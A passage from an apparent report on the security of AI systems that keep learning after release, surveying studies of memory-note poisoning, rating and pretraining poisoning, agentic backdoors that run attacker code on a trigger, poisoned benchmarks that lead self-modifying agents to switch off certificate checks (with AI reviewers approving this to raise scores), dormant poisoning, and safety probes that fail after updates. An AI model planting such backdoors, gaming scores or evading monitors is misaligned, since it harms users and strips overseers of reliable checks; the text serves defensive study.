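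Deleting a single note is harder than deleting all of them, because copies may remain. To remove a fact from ChatGPT's memory, a user has to delete the saved memory and the chat it came from. OpenAI also tells users to check the memory summary, other chats, files and connected apps. An agent may have written other notes or programs based on the bad note, and Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing those.

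Correcting a note may not be enough to stop agents from following it. Vaid added a line to the shared record saying that an audit had rejected a previously accepted cheat and penalised the agent responsible. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, so most agents still followed the bad example. Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat from the record would stop it from spreading.

A change in the weights can't be deleted like a note. Training usually alters a great many weights slightly, and each of them affects many behaviours. Suppose a model starts with weights *w*₀ and receives three updates:

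*w*₃ = *w*₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃

Subtracting Δ₁ might not remove a bad habit that the first update taught the model. Training calculated Δ₂ and Δ₃ for a model that already had the habit, perhaps using users' reactions to the habit, so both would have been different without the first update. The subtraction would therefore produce a model that nobody had trained or tested.

The engineer could instead return to *w*₀ and lose everything the model had learned since. At Cursor's fastest pace, a fault that went unnoticed for a week would have more than 30 later checkpoints built on it. OpenAI had an easier case in April 2025, because it had only one update to reverse and the previous version was available. It recognised the problem within three days, but fully restoring the old model still took about 24 hours.

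More training can keep what a system has usefully learned, but it may not remove the fault. When Shao and colleagues gave one of their self-trained models more training, its share of safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

Engineers can make weight changes easier to undo by keeping them separate from the original weights. In low-rank adaptation, they leave the original weights unchanged and train a small additional set called an adapter. Removing the adapter restores the original model. But if the adapter has learned one unwanted behavior along with many useful ones, engineers still have no simple way to remove only the unwanted one.

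## Attackers who teach the system

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to pick up language from the people who talked to it. Tay was soon praising Hitler. Microsoft shut it down about 16 hours after launch and blamed a "coordinated attack". CNN (2016) reported that users could make Tay post anything by telling it to "repeat after me". Those posts required no learning, so the common account that malicious users taught Tay to be racist is only partly right.

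When a bot repeats an insult on command, the damage ends with that post, but a bot that has learned the insult may use it on people who have never dealt with the attacker. An attacker who wants this lasting effect can poison the system, which means trying to change its behaviour by planting material in what it learns from.

### How one lesson reaches other people

Suppose a customer talks the online shop's AI assistant into an undeserved refund. The customer gets a free pair of shoes, but the assistant is as strict as before once the conversation ends. An attacker can do more damage if the assistant keeps notes that it uses with every customer.

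The attacker might report that a power bank has swollen. The assistant refunds the money at once and says not to post the item back, which is correct because a damaged battery can catch fire. The attacker replies that any delay might have burned the house down, and leaves a five-star rating. Overnight, the shop's software gives the conversation a high score and selects it for the assistant to learn from. The assistant condenses it into a note that says to refund electrical goods immediately and not ask for them back, but doesn't mention the swollen battery. A week later, another customer asks to return working headphones. The software retrieves the note, and the customer gets a refund and keeps the headphones.

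The number of wrong refunds is

conversations per day × share that retrieve the note × share in which the assistant follows it × days until someone removes it

If the shop has 1,000 conversations a day, a note comes up in 3% of them, and the assistant follows it half the time, the shop makes 15 wrong refunds a day. If staff take a month to notice, that is 450 wrong refunds from one conversation. But every stage has to work. If the software had never selected the conversation, the attacker would have gained only the first refund.

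*OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of attack on agents that review their past work and write rules for themselves. The attacker had only an ordinary user's access. The poisoned cases contained correct solutions that would fail on most other problems, along with warnings of disaster if the agent used any other method. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 59% of later school maths problems, 52% of medical questions and 72% of tasks involving tools, where the attacker aimed to make the agent waste steps. One agent's accuracy in maths fell from 92.9% to 38.6%. Without the warnings, the attack succeeded on only 15% of the maths problems.

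The bad rules persisted, and after 50 more ordinary queries the attack still succeeded on 72% of the tool tasks. Wang and colleagues also added an AI auditor that screened inputs and memories for harmful or false content. In maths, the auditor cut the success rates of four other attacks to below 15% but reduced this one's only to 40%, because each poisoned case was correct when judged alone.

The attack was weak when ordinary cases made up most of the batch the agent reviewed, and strongest when the batch contained only the attacker's cases. In a busy shop, honest customers would supply nearly all of the day's conversations. Wang and colleagues also assumed that the agent would apply a rule learned from one user to everybody. That assumption doesn't hold for ChatGPT's memory, which belongs to a single user, but it does hold for a notes file shared by a company's agents.

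### What each attacker controls

The attackers differ in which parts of the previous section's learning formula, new *z* = *U*(*z*, *x*, *y*, *r*), they can influence. A user chooses the message *x* and often the rating *r*. An outsider can affect the weights in the starting state *z* without ever using the system, by posting text that its developer later trains on. An insider may be able to change *U*, the rule that determines what the system learns.

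| Attacker | Access needed | Cost | What investigators can trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | An account on a system that shares what it learns | Hours of work, perhaps a few hundred ratings | The account, if the logs connect lessons to conversations |
| Outsider | Somewhere public to post | Often thousands of posts and months of waiting, with no guarantee that a developer will use any of them | The page, but seldom the person behind it |
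| Insider | Permission to edit the learning data, the graders or the rule that selects updates | Little work, but the risk of dismissal and prison | The login and the edit, which may look like normal work |

### Users who poison the ratings

Many developers train their models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who exploits this to spread a falsehood, such as the existence of an invented animal called a wag. A user can't write the model's answers, so the attacker asked the model to choose at random between a true and a false statement, then gave the false one a good rating.

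The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. One person giving one rating a minute could produce 200 ratings in under three and a half hours. For comparison, the experiment also included an attacker who could write training examples directly.

| How the falsehood entered the training data | How often the model chose it in a multiple-choice question |
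|---|---|
| It didn't | 5% |
| Through a user's prompts and ratings | 51% |
| The same, with the target question added to the prompts | 65% |
| Through direct access to the training data | 97% |

The gap was wider when the model had to answer an open question, such as what a wag is. With direct access, the attacker succeeded 93% of the time. The user's 200 ratings had no real effect, and 5,000 poisoned ratings in a set of 10,000 produced the false answer only 16% of the time.

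Ratings more easily changed how the model wrote code. In 60% of open-ended coding tasks, the poisoned model wrote code that switched off the certificate check, which confirms that a website is genuine. Without this check, someone on the same network could impersonate the site and read what the program sends. The model could already write both versions of the code, so the ratings only had to change which one it tended to write.

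Honest ratings did little to weaken the attack. In a test with fake financial news, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones raised the model's rate of choosing the false headline from 34% to 73%. But a product with millions of users collects far more than 10,000 ratings, and Hillel and colleagues did not simulate the checks that a large company might run on them. The effect was much weaker, at 11%, with a second common training method.

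### Outsiders who plant documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of a model's training text, often put at 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models would be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would need more poisoned documents. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach a simple backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

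One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the text, as previously assumed, that would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

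One likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so it does little to teach the model a different response. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

A model that produces gibberish is mostly a nuisance. The experiment also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

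Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a much more dangerous behaviour would survive later training. They poisoned only the initial training text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. When a trigger appeared, an agent was supposed to download and run a program that the attacker controlled. The two triggers were a rare string of symbols and any file path containing "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's machines.

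| Model size | Success with the file path | Success with the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The agents almost never ran the command without the trigger, and they did as well as clean agents on ordinary tests. But Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every task and counted a success if it ran the command in at least one of them. Their figure of 92.7% is therefore compatible with a success rate as low as 8% per attempt, which is still dangerous in a product that thousands of people use every day.

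These results also required poison in 0.1% of the text, or roughly half a million short documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on 1.4% of tasks, in a single training run. Those 2,500 documents contained about as much text in total as the 250 that reliably produced gibberish. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple behaviour, and we can't infer from it how many documents a more useful attack would need.

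An outsider also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on web pages. They examined about 182,000 pages from a public web archive and simulated the posting instead of doing it on real sites. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters of one openly published training set:

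0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comments, so the attacker would post about 6,300, which automated software could do.

But 250 comments are not equivalent to the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, because the comments averaged under 40 words and the documents were roughly 30 times as long. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. In a test, such rewriting eliminated gibberish attacks, but about two-thirds of false claims survived.

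Graf and colleagues also tested whether poisoned text could plant an opinion in a model, such as a preference for Boeing over Airbus. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the training text raised the preference for the attacker's choice from 52.5% to 71.5%. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions, the poisoned model's preference was less than three percentage points above a clean model's. Larger models lost more of the planted preference than smaller ones, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiment larger models kept more of the backdoor. Perhaps the results differ because later training includes many ordinary questions, which can correct a general bias, but rarely includes a backdoor's trigger.

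### Outsiders who write the benchmark

A self-modifying coding agent proposes a change to its own tools or instructions, tries it on a benchmark (a set of test tasks) and keeps it if the score improves. Whoever writes the benchmark therefore has a lot of influence over what the agent becomes. In 1984, Ken Thompson described a compiler, a program that turns source code into software, that could secretly put a backdoor into every later version of itself. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) asked whether a poisoned benchmark could do something similar to coding agents.

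Their benchmark had five tasks that involved fetching data from a website. The test servers all had untrusted certificates, so an agent could pass only by switching off the certificate check, which can be legitimate on a company's internal test server. After the agents had modified themselves for several rounds, the researchers gave them ten ordinary tasks three times each, with genuine websites and no reason to switch off the check. The table gives the number of insecure solutions out of 30, including for some poisoned agents that kept modifying themselves using other benchmarks.

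| System and model | Clean benchmark only | Poisoned benchmark | Then a clean one | Then a general security one | Then one aimed at this flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Qwen3.5 | 0 | 30 | 28 | 27 | 8 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, Qwen3.5 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

A clean benchmark didn't help. A genuine website works with or without the check, so the insecure code passed and the agents had no reason to remove the bad instruction. Only a benchmark designed by someone who already knew about the flaw made a large difference.

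In the second system, a committee of three AI reviewers examines every proposed change. In the runs with Qwen3.5, all three endorsed switching off the check everywhere as a way to raise the score. When Roesner and Kohno added a security reviewer, it approved the change in the first round and objected in the next.

The attack worked only after Roesner and Kohno altered the Darwin Gödel Machine's usual instruction to its agent to avoid improvements that suit only one benchmark. Even then, it failed with two other models, including Sonnet 4.5. They also tried to teach several other flaws, without success. Their main benchmark contained only poisoned tasks, and they don't know whether a few such tasks hidden among hundreds of ordinary ones would have the same effect.

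### Poison that appears only after more training

Unlike an ordinary backdoor, which needs a trigger in the input, dormant poisoning takes effect when the weights change. The model behaves safely when its supplier releases it, but becomes harmful after a customer fine-tunes it on harmless data.

The attacker must be able to alter the model's weights before release. They simulate the training that a customer is likely to do, then adjust the model so that it behaves safely before this training and harmfully after it. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (Lee, Patil and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack from text to actions, such as sending someone's private information to a stranger. After harmless fine-tuning, agents using models with 3 to 8 billion parameters took harmful actions in up to 93.9% of tests. They also took harmful actions that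 the attacker had not trained, and one model could hide several harmful behaviours at once.

Their defence exploits the attacker's need to make the model look safe at release. Before fine-tuning, the customer records how the model responds to a set of harmful requests. Before each training step, the software previews the weights *w*′ that the step would produce and compares them with the original weights *w*₀:

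δ = ℓ(*w*′) − ℓ(*w*₀)

Here ℓ measures how unlikely the model is to give its original safe response, so a positive δ means the step would make the model less safe. In that case, the software adds a penalty that pushes training in another direction. It also adds a penalty if the step would make the model more likely to refuse a harmless version of the same request. It doesn't penalize other steps, which helps the model stay useful.

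The defence reduced harmful actions to at most 14.2%, or about one test in seven, which is still high for an agent that can send email. In models that only produce text, it reduced harmful answers from as much as 92.5% to at most 2.0%. Customers need control over the training process to use the defence, and an insider with the same control could switch it off.

Dormant poisoning is a particular problem for a system that learns by changing its weights, because its normal operation supplies the extra training that can activate the poisoned behaviour. However, Lee and colleagues tested separate fine-tuning on prepared data, and learning from live users might not have the same effect.

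### Why insiders have the strongest position

Hillel and colleagues' experiment gives the most direct comparison. With the same number of poisoned examples, direct access to the training data raised the attack's success rate on multiple-choice questions from 65% to 97%. An insider doesn't have to get the model to produce the wording or get it past a filter. Being able to add examples late in training also helps, because further clean training can weaken a backdoor.

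Developers often use people's preferences to train a reward model, which scores answers during later training. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found that poisoned preference data made the reward model strongly favour the attacker's kind of answer. The reward model can then pass this preference on to the system through every answer it scores.

An insider who controls the rule for selecting training examples may not need to write any poisoned data. Cursor accidentally taught Composer to issue broken commands by discarding certain examples. An insider could make the same kind of change on purpose, and the model would then learn a harmful habit from ordinary customers' work.

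Insiders are also few, work under their own names and may need a colleague's approval, whereas anyone can open an account and start rating answers. Attempts by users are therefore probably much more common, although the insider route is the most powerful.

### Why blame is hard to assign

Suppose the shop discovers the bad refund note. The assistant wrote it based on a customer's report that may have been true. The software selected the conversation under a rule an engineer wrote months earlier. The customer can say the report was honest, and the engineer can say nobody could have foreseen how the assistant would summarise it. Both may be right, since the assistant can learn bad rules from harmless experience, without any attacker.

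Investigators have less evidence if the lesson is stored in the model's weights, because training combines examples from thousands of people in the same weights. They could retrain the model without one suspect's examples and see whether the behaviour disappears. But testing 20 suspects separately would take 20 training runs, and the results could still mislead them if several accounts had each supplied enough poisoned examples to cause the behaviour alone.

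Insiders can give the most plausible innocent explanations for an attack. An engineer who loosens a filter can say that it was removing too much good data, which is a common reason for loosening one. An insider who knows what the filters accept could also post the poisoned data on a public website under a false name, to make the attack look like an outsider's work. Someone who poisons a benchmark could defend its contents by pointing out that some real servers use certificates like the ones in Roesner and Kohno's tests.

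If each note listed the conversations it came from, the shop could at least find the customer and delete any other notes based on the same conversation. But these records would not show what the customer intended.

### How far the experiments carry over

Researchers trained only small models by current standards in these experiments, and it is not clear that larger ones would be safer. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors took hold better in larger models, while Graf and colleagues found that planted opinions faded more in larger models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion, though it relied on very few training runs. Wang and colleagues' attack on agents' notes was about twice as successful in maths against GPT-4o as against the smaller GPT-4o mini. On balance,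 the evidence suggests that more capable models are more vulnerable, but none of it comes from training a frontier model.

The attackers in these experiments also had some help. Wang and colleagues' attacker knew that the agent would turn conversations into rules. Roesner and Kohno's attacker needed a victim to adopt the benchmark, and Lee and colleagues' attacker controlled the model before release. These assumptions are reasonable for an insider or a supplier, but less so for a stranger. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew much less about how the developer would train the agent, but they put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, so their attacker never had to get past a filter.

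Most of the experiments skip part of the path in this way. A 92.7% success rate among models that had learned from enough poisoned documents would be a poor guide to the attacker's overall chances if a document had a 0.13% chance of entering the data. Real products may have further defences, such as limits on new accounts or checks for many similar ratings. Companies don't publish enough about these for outsiders to estimate how many attacks they would stop. On the other hand, the researchers had limited budgets, and a determined attacker could try many variations and keep the one that worked.

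Few real attacks on learning are publicly documented. Tay is the best known, and some of its worst posts involved no learning. ByteDance's intern interfered with training, but even his accusers say he ruined experiments, not that he taught a model to serve someone. There is no well-documented public case of an attacker using ratings or planted documents to put a lasting backdoor into a frontier model. The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because a good backdoor would be hard to discover.

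The April 2025 GPT-4o update, which made the model more flattering, may be more informative, although nobody was attacking the system. OpenAI believed that honest users' ratings helped cause the flattery. If so, a large group of dishonest users might be able to deliberately change how a major product behaves.

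## Whether test results hold for a system that keeps learning

Honest users' ratings and attackers' documents can both change a model after its developer has tested it. Either way, the test results describe the model as it was before the change. Several researchers have concluded that security evidence about a learning system expires. Their argument has five steps:

1. Test results describe the version that the testers examined.
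2. A system that learns in use becomes a different version.
3. The difference can affect the properties they tested.
4. No affordable test puts a limit on the difference.
5. The results therefore lose force as the system goes on learning.

The argument comes mainly from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay by Fazl Barez. Barez imagines a coding assistant that refuses to write malware when testers ask, and then learns from its users. Many people who argue with a refusal are honest security professionals or annoyed programmers. If the assistant learns from what satisfies them, it learns that people who push back usually have a good reason, and it gradually refuses less. The results of the refusal tests then no longer describe how it behaves, even though nobody has attacked it.

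Wilf-Townsend's *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion about the law. An audit before release might find that a model gives little help with biological weapons, but a university laboratory could then teach it more during legitimate research. Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* adds that alignment training, like testing, depends on the model staying fixed, and that both cost too much to repeat continually. Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* raises the same problem for technical alignment research.

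### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose testers send a model 3,000 harmful requests and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

The probability of seeing no failures in the test falls to 5% when the failure rate *p* is about 0.1%. A model with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%.

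The calculation assumes that the testers recognise every failure and that the requests are independent and typical of those the model will receive. If the 3,000 requests consist of 100 requests in 30 wordings each, and the model treats all the wordings alike, the testers have only 100 independent tests and can rule out only failure rates above about 3%. An attacker also keeps looking for the rare requests that work, rather than choosing requests at random.

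Even under perfect conditions, the 0.1% applies to one version. Some of the evidence carries over if the testers know how much the model's behaviour has changed, because a new version can fail only where the old one failed or where its answer is different:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of answers that changed

If an update changes 2% of the answers to harmful requests, the limit rises from 0.1% to 2.1%. Most of the changed answers may be harmless or even better, but the old tests can't show that. Since people want a learning system to change its answers, this limit soon becomes too loose to be useful.

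### Frequent new releases

Providers already replace their models often, and nobody concludes that testing is pointless. Cursor can update its coding model, Composer, every five hours, but it tests each checkpoint before release. The argument that continual learning makes testing pointless is much weaker for a system that is tested before each update is released.

The concern that test results go out of date is still partly justified, because only quick tests fit into five hours. Experts testing whether a model would help someone make biological weapons may need weeks. A system like Composer could therefore have fresh evidence that it writes working code but much older evidence that it is safe. The gap would be wider in a system that changed its weights during conversations, because people would be using the new version before anyone had tested it.

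No frontier model is publicly known to learn in that way, so the argument is partly about systems that don't exist yet.

### Why small updates can matter

Even a small update can change a property that testers have checked, because training on one thing can change another that seems unrelated. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a model whose developer rewarded a "Nerdy" personality, which made the model mention goblins more often. In a more serious case they cite, training models on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made them behave badly in many other situations.

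*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually strict limit on updates. Companies often save space by rounding a model's weights to a few possible values, so many slightly different weights share the same stored value. Liu and colleagues taught models new facts by moving each weight only within its rounding interval. Rounding the weights again restored the released file exactly, and an operator could remove the new facts by subtraction. The researchers checked 6.9 billion weights in one model after each of six lessons, in two separate runs, and every weight rounded back to its released value.

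This puts a strict, checkable limit on how far the weights can move. However, Liu and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the original test results apply to the updated model, because the model in use behaves differently from the released file. In one run, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 8.2 points after the first lesson. Limiting the weights therefore does not limit behaviour, but it does guarantee a way back to the version that testers examined.

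### The cost of testing again

Testing a system after every update would solve the problem if it were affordable. A large AI company can easily afford to run 3,000 automatic tests a day on one shared model. But Chan considers a future in which each of the 500 largest American companies has its own model, updated every minute. That would produce 720,000 new versions a day, and running 3,000 tests on each would mean more than 2 billion tests a day. The claim that no affordable test exists is therefore much more plausible for systems that learn separately for each customer.

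Repeating a test also detects changes only in the property it measures. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on further training of existing models, points out that such training may damage abilities that tests of the new skill don't cover. Detecting this damage requires a broad set of tests and a comparison with the starting checkpoint.

If the system learns from the test conversations, it may learn to do well on the tests without becoming safer. Testers can prevent this by switching off learning during the tests. That doesn't help with another possibility Barez raises, in which a system learns during ordinary use to recognise the formal, systematic questions testers ask and answers them more cautiously.

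Developers could instead test the learning process before release by letting many copies learn from simulated users. But copies that start out identical can come to behave differently as they serve different customers. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that even tiny differences in early experience could have large effects on behaviour, and that a system might settle into one of several stable patterns, some of which no simulation reaches. Simulations can therefore prove that a danger exists but can't rule one out, however many runs are clean. They also say that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in practice, and a well-designed learning rule might avoid them.

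### A daily risk over a year

Suppose a system updates once a day, and each update has a 0.1% chance of silently breaking a property that testers had confirmed, such as refusing to write malware. The chance that this happens at least once in a year is

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 31%

The 0.1% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real risk. The calculation also assumes that every update is equally risky and independent of the others, and that nobody notices or repairs the damage. With the same risk per update, a system that updated every five hours would have an 83% chance of losing the property within a year.

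The 31% may be much too high if the updates are correlated. Suppose one system in ten is fragile and has a 1% chance of losing the property at each update, while the other nine never lose it. The average risk at the first update is still 0.1%, but only about 10% of the systems lose the property within a year. Each fragile system, however, has a 97% chance of losing it in that time. If thousands of customers share the same weights, an update that removes the property from one copy removes it from all of them on the same day.

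Updates that are harmless individually can also add up to serious damage. Suppose each daily update shifts the refusal rate by 0.05 percentage points. If the direction is random, the shifts mostly cancel out, and the rate typically moves by about one point in a year. If users' ratings always push towards fewer refusals, the rate falls by about 18 points.

Testers would struggle to detect a drop in the refusal rate from 99% to 98.95% between one version and the next, because that would take more than 300,000 tests of each version. Comparing each version with the original would work much better. If the rate fell by the same amount every day, the gap would be three points after two months, and a few hundred tests would probably reveal it. Slow drift is therefore easier to catch than the size of each step suggests, provided that testers measure the right property and keep the original version.

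The calculation is too optimistic when there is an active attacker, who can repeat whatever works and choose changes that the tests don't cover, as the poisoning experiments showed. If this raised the daily risk to 1%, the chance of losing the property would reach 31% after 37 days.

### How safety training loses the last word

After a model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, developers usually train it to refuse dangerous requests and behave honestly. They then stop updating it, so its later work can't overwrite the safety training.

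*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the "last-mover advantage" and argues that a model that learns in use would lose it. Use becomes another stage of training, one that rewards success at the job. The essay compares this to employees, who may become less honest about their time if their employer rewards billable hours. A developer can remove training tasks that encourage dishonesty, but has much less control over the jobs customers give the model.

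Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training text would lose some of its value too, because a system that keeps learning may come across that material later. An attacker could also supply it one piece at a time. That is harder to detect than a harmful fine-tuning dataset, which the provider can inspect as a whole before training begins.

The safety training might survive if the model stored it separately from what it learns in use. Barez objects that there is no firewall between "safety weights" and "capability weights". Chan is more hopeful and asks whether models could have a stable core of values, much as people revise everyday beliefs far more easily than the rules of logic. There is some support for this. Research that Chan cites found that fine-tuning can leave a model's existing mechanisms in place and add only a shallow "wrapper" around them. *What are the real problems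 of continual learning?* also notes that a model often keeps its knowledge of earlier tasks when it learns new ones.

But safety training comes late, so it may be one of the shallow layers. According to Chan's slides, Jack Morris turned OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b back into something like a raw text predictor by training it on a small collection of web text. A model that has stopped refusing may still contain everything it needs to refuse. That would make it easier to repair, but it would be unsafe until someone repaired it.

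Developers could also repeat some safety training before each update reaches users, so that safety training again comes last. That would work for a system like Composer, which already pauses between versions, but not for one that changes its weights during a conversation.

### Monitors tuned to the old version

Companies also rely on monitors to catch what a model fails to refuse. One kind, called a probe, takes little compute. It calculates a score from the numbers that the model computes internally while processing a request, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Learning can change those numbers, so a single update could weaken both the model's refusals and the monitor that should catch the resulting failures.

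Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested whether probes that flag harmful requests still work after the model is updated. They used 16 real updates to public models. They set each probe to flag 1% of harmless requests and did not adjust it after the update. In the worst case, the share of harmless requests flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. For a service with a million harmless requests a day, that would mean about 150,000 false alarms a day instead of about 10,000. After a different update, the share of harmful requests that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%.

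In both cases the probe still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost as well as before, but the update had shifted the scores of both kinds of request while the threshold stayed the same. An engineer who checked only the ranking, which is a common way to judge a probe, would have missed the problem. But after four later training steps on models that were already well advanced, the share of harmful requests caught changed by less than five percentage points.

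Real updates seem to do less damage than those simulated in one study. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of artificial noise to a model's internal numbers. A toxicity classifier then did no better than chance but remained confident. The real updates hardly affected the probes' ranking, so random noise probably doesn't imitate training well. The simulation still shows that a monitor can remain confident after it stops working.

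Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that monitors performed much worse after fine-tuning in 43% to 54% of tests, compared with 1% to 3% when engineers only compressed the model. This is a concern for systems that learn by changing their weights, because their updates are much more like fine-tuning than compression.

Duan also found a repair that needs few resources. It translates the new model's internal numbers back into the form the probe was built for, and it restored enough of the ranking in all 111 cases that needed repair. But when Shire and Kim tried similar repairs, the false-alarm rate often stayed far from its target. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless requests worked better, but it gave insiders a way to weaken the monitor. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the stored requests with carefully chosen harmful ones, the reset monitor caught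 less than 2% of harmful requests.

These repairs weaken the claim that monitors must stop working when the old version of the model is replaced. But someone has to know that the model has changed and recheck the monitor, and there is no obvious time to do this when a system learns continuously.

### Why people are a poor comparison

Employers vet people once and then trust them for years, even though people change too. If that is reasonable, it may seem unfair to demand new evidence about a system every time it learns something.

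Besides vetting new hires, employers limit access, keep logs and require a second person's approval, partly because most known insiders turned harmful after joining. The comparison with employees supports the view that evidence about character goes out of date. It also suggests that a company can use a system with outdated test results, as long as it limits the damage the system could do.

People change separately and usually slowly. One of a company's 200 engineers may turn against it, but all 200 won't do so overnight, whereas 200 AI agents running on shared weights could all change with a single update. Colleagues also have long experience of how people behave under pressure or when hiding something, but nobody has comparable experience with systems that rewrite their own weights.

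### Which form of the argument survives

The argument against relying on old test results is strong when a system changes its weights during use, shares the changes among many users and has no limit on how much it can change. People can't read what such a system has learned, and anything bad it learns from one user affects all of them. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, argues that self-modifying agents are harder to govern when they change quickly and when people can't easily observe or reverse the changes. Such a system meets all these conditions, and its old test results are evidence only about an earlier version of it.

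The argument that test results may no longer hold once a system learns is much weaker for a model with frozen weights and a limited store of readable notes. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes agents of this kind, which turn their experience into rules in ordinary language. Deleting all the rules returns such an agent to the state that testers examined.

Some of the argument still applies to readable notes. The experiments on drift showed that notes from harmless tasks can make agents less safe, so someone could read every note and still not see the danger. Testers also can't try every combination of notes unless the store is very small. Just 20 notes, each either in the prompt or not, give more than a million combinations. But testers can at least try the notes that an agent has stored.

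Systems such as Composer, whose changes nobody can read but which pass tests before release, fall between these extremes. So do the models of Liu and colleagues, whose changes are unreadable but reversible. For all of these systems, the age of a test result matters less than how much the system has learned since. A system that changes its weights during conversations may differ from the tested version within hours, while one that has learned nothing for a year is still the system the testers examined, although attackers may have found new ways to exploit it.

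## Keeping assurance while the system changes

The operator of a learning system can preserve assurance by controlling how much the system learns between tests. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has the security properties its maker claims. Most of the methods come from ordinary software engineering, where engineers check changes before customers receive them.

### From a conversation to a tested update

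Suppose the online shop now improves its assistant by changing the weights. Once a week, software trains a copy on recent conversations while customers keep using the approved version. This week, the shop wants the assistant to handle returns of electrical goods better.

When the software saves a conversation, it also records which account took part, which version of the assistant replied and anyone who later edits the text. If the fraud team discovers that one attacker ran three accounts, it can find everything those accounts contributed and leave it out of the system's training data. These records help against malicious users but not against drift, because honest customers can also give misleading feedback. An insider who can write to the records can forge them.

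The shop then quarantines the conversations for two weeks. The delay gives the fraud team time to ban accounts and customers time to report that an answer they rated highly was wrong. The shop can also cap the number of ratings each account contributes. If an attack needs 200 poisoned ratings and the cap is five, the attacker needs 40 accounts. But an attacker can wait two weeks, and a true story about a swollen battery would pass inspection. An insider can add examples after the quarantine ends.

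The delay would be a serious drawback for some companies. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor updates Composer so often partly because each version should learn from its own work. Learning from an older version's work is harder, and training is then more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps. At Composer's fastest pace, a two-week quarantine would mean learning from the work of a version 67 releases old.

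After training, engineers give the new version and the last approved checkpoint the same questions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, recommends building such tests from past failures and incidents. Using the same questions makes small changes easier to see. Suppose that, out of 1,000 harmful requests, the new version obeys 12 that the old one refused and refuses two that the old one obeyed. If the update had made no real difference, a result at least this bad would occur less than 1% of the time.

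These tests catch drift in whatever the shop measures, especially if engineers also compare the new version with the original. They miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't among the test questions. An insider who can edit the questions can make almost any version pass.

### A limit on what may change

An update can pass its tests and still change many answers that nobody meant to change. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose that developers declare in advance which requests an update should affect. The developer publishes a hash of this declaration before training so that nobody can change the declaration afterwards. Engineers then run the old and new versions on ordinary requests that the declaration doesn't cover and count how often the decisions differ, which they can do without knowing the right answers.

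Usama and Qadir tried this mainly with multiple-choice questions from 11 subject areas. The table shows three updates to a model with 7 billion parameters. The news update taught the model to file science and technology stories under business.

| Update | Decisions changed inside the declared area | Decisions changed outside it | Share of all changes that fell inside |
|---|---|---|---|
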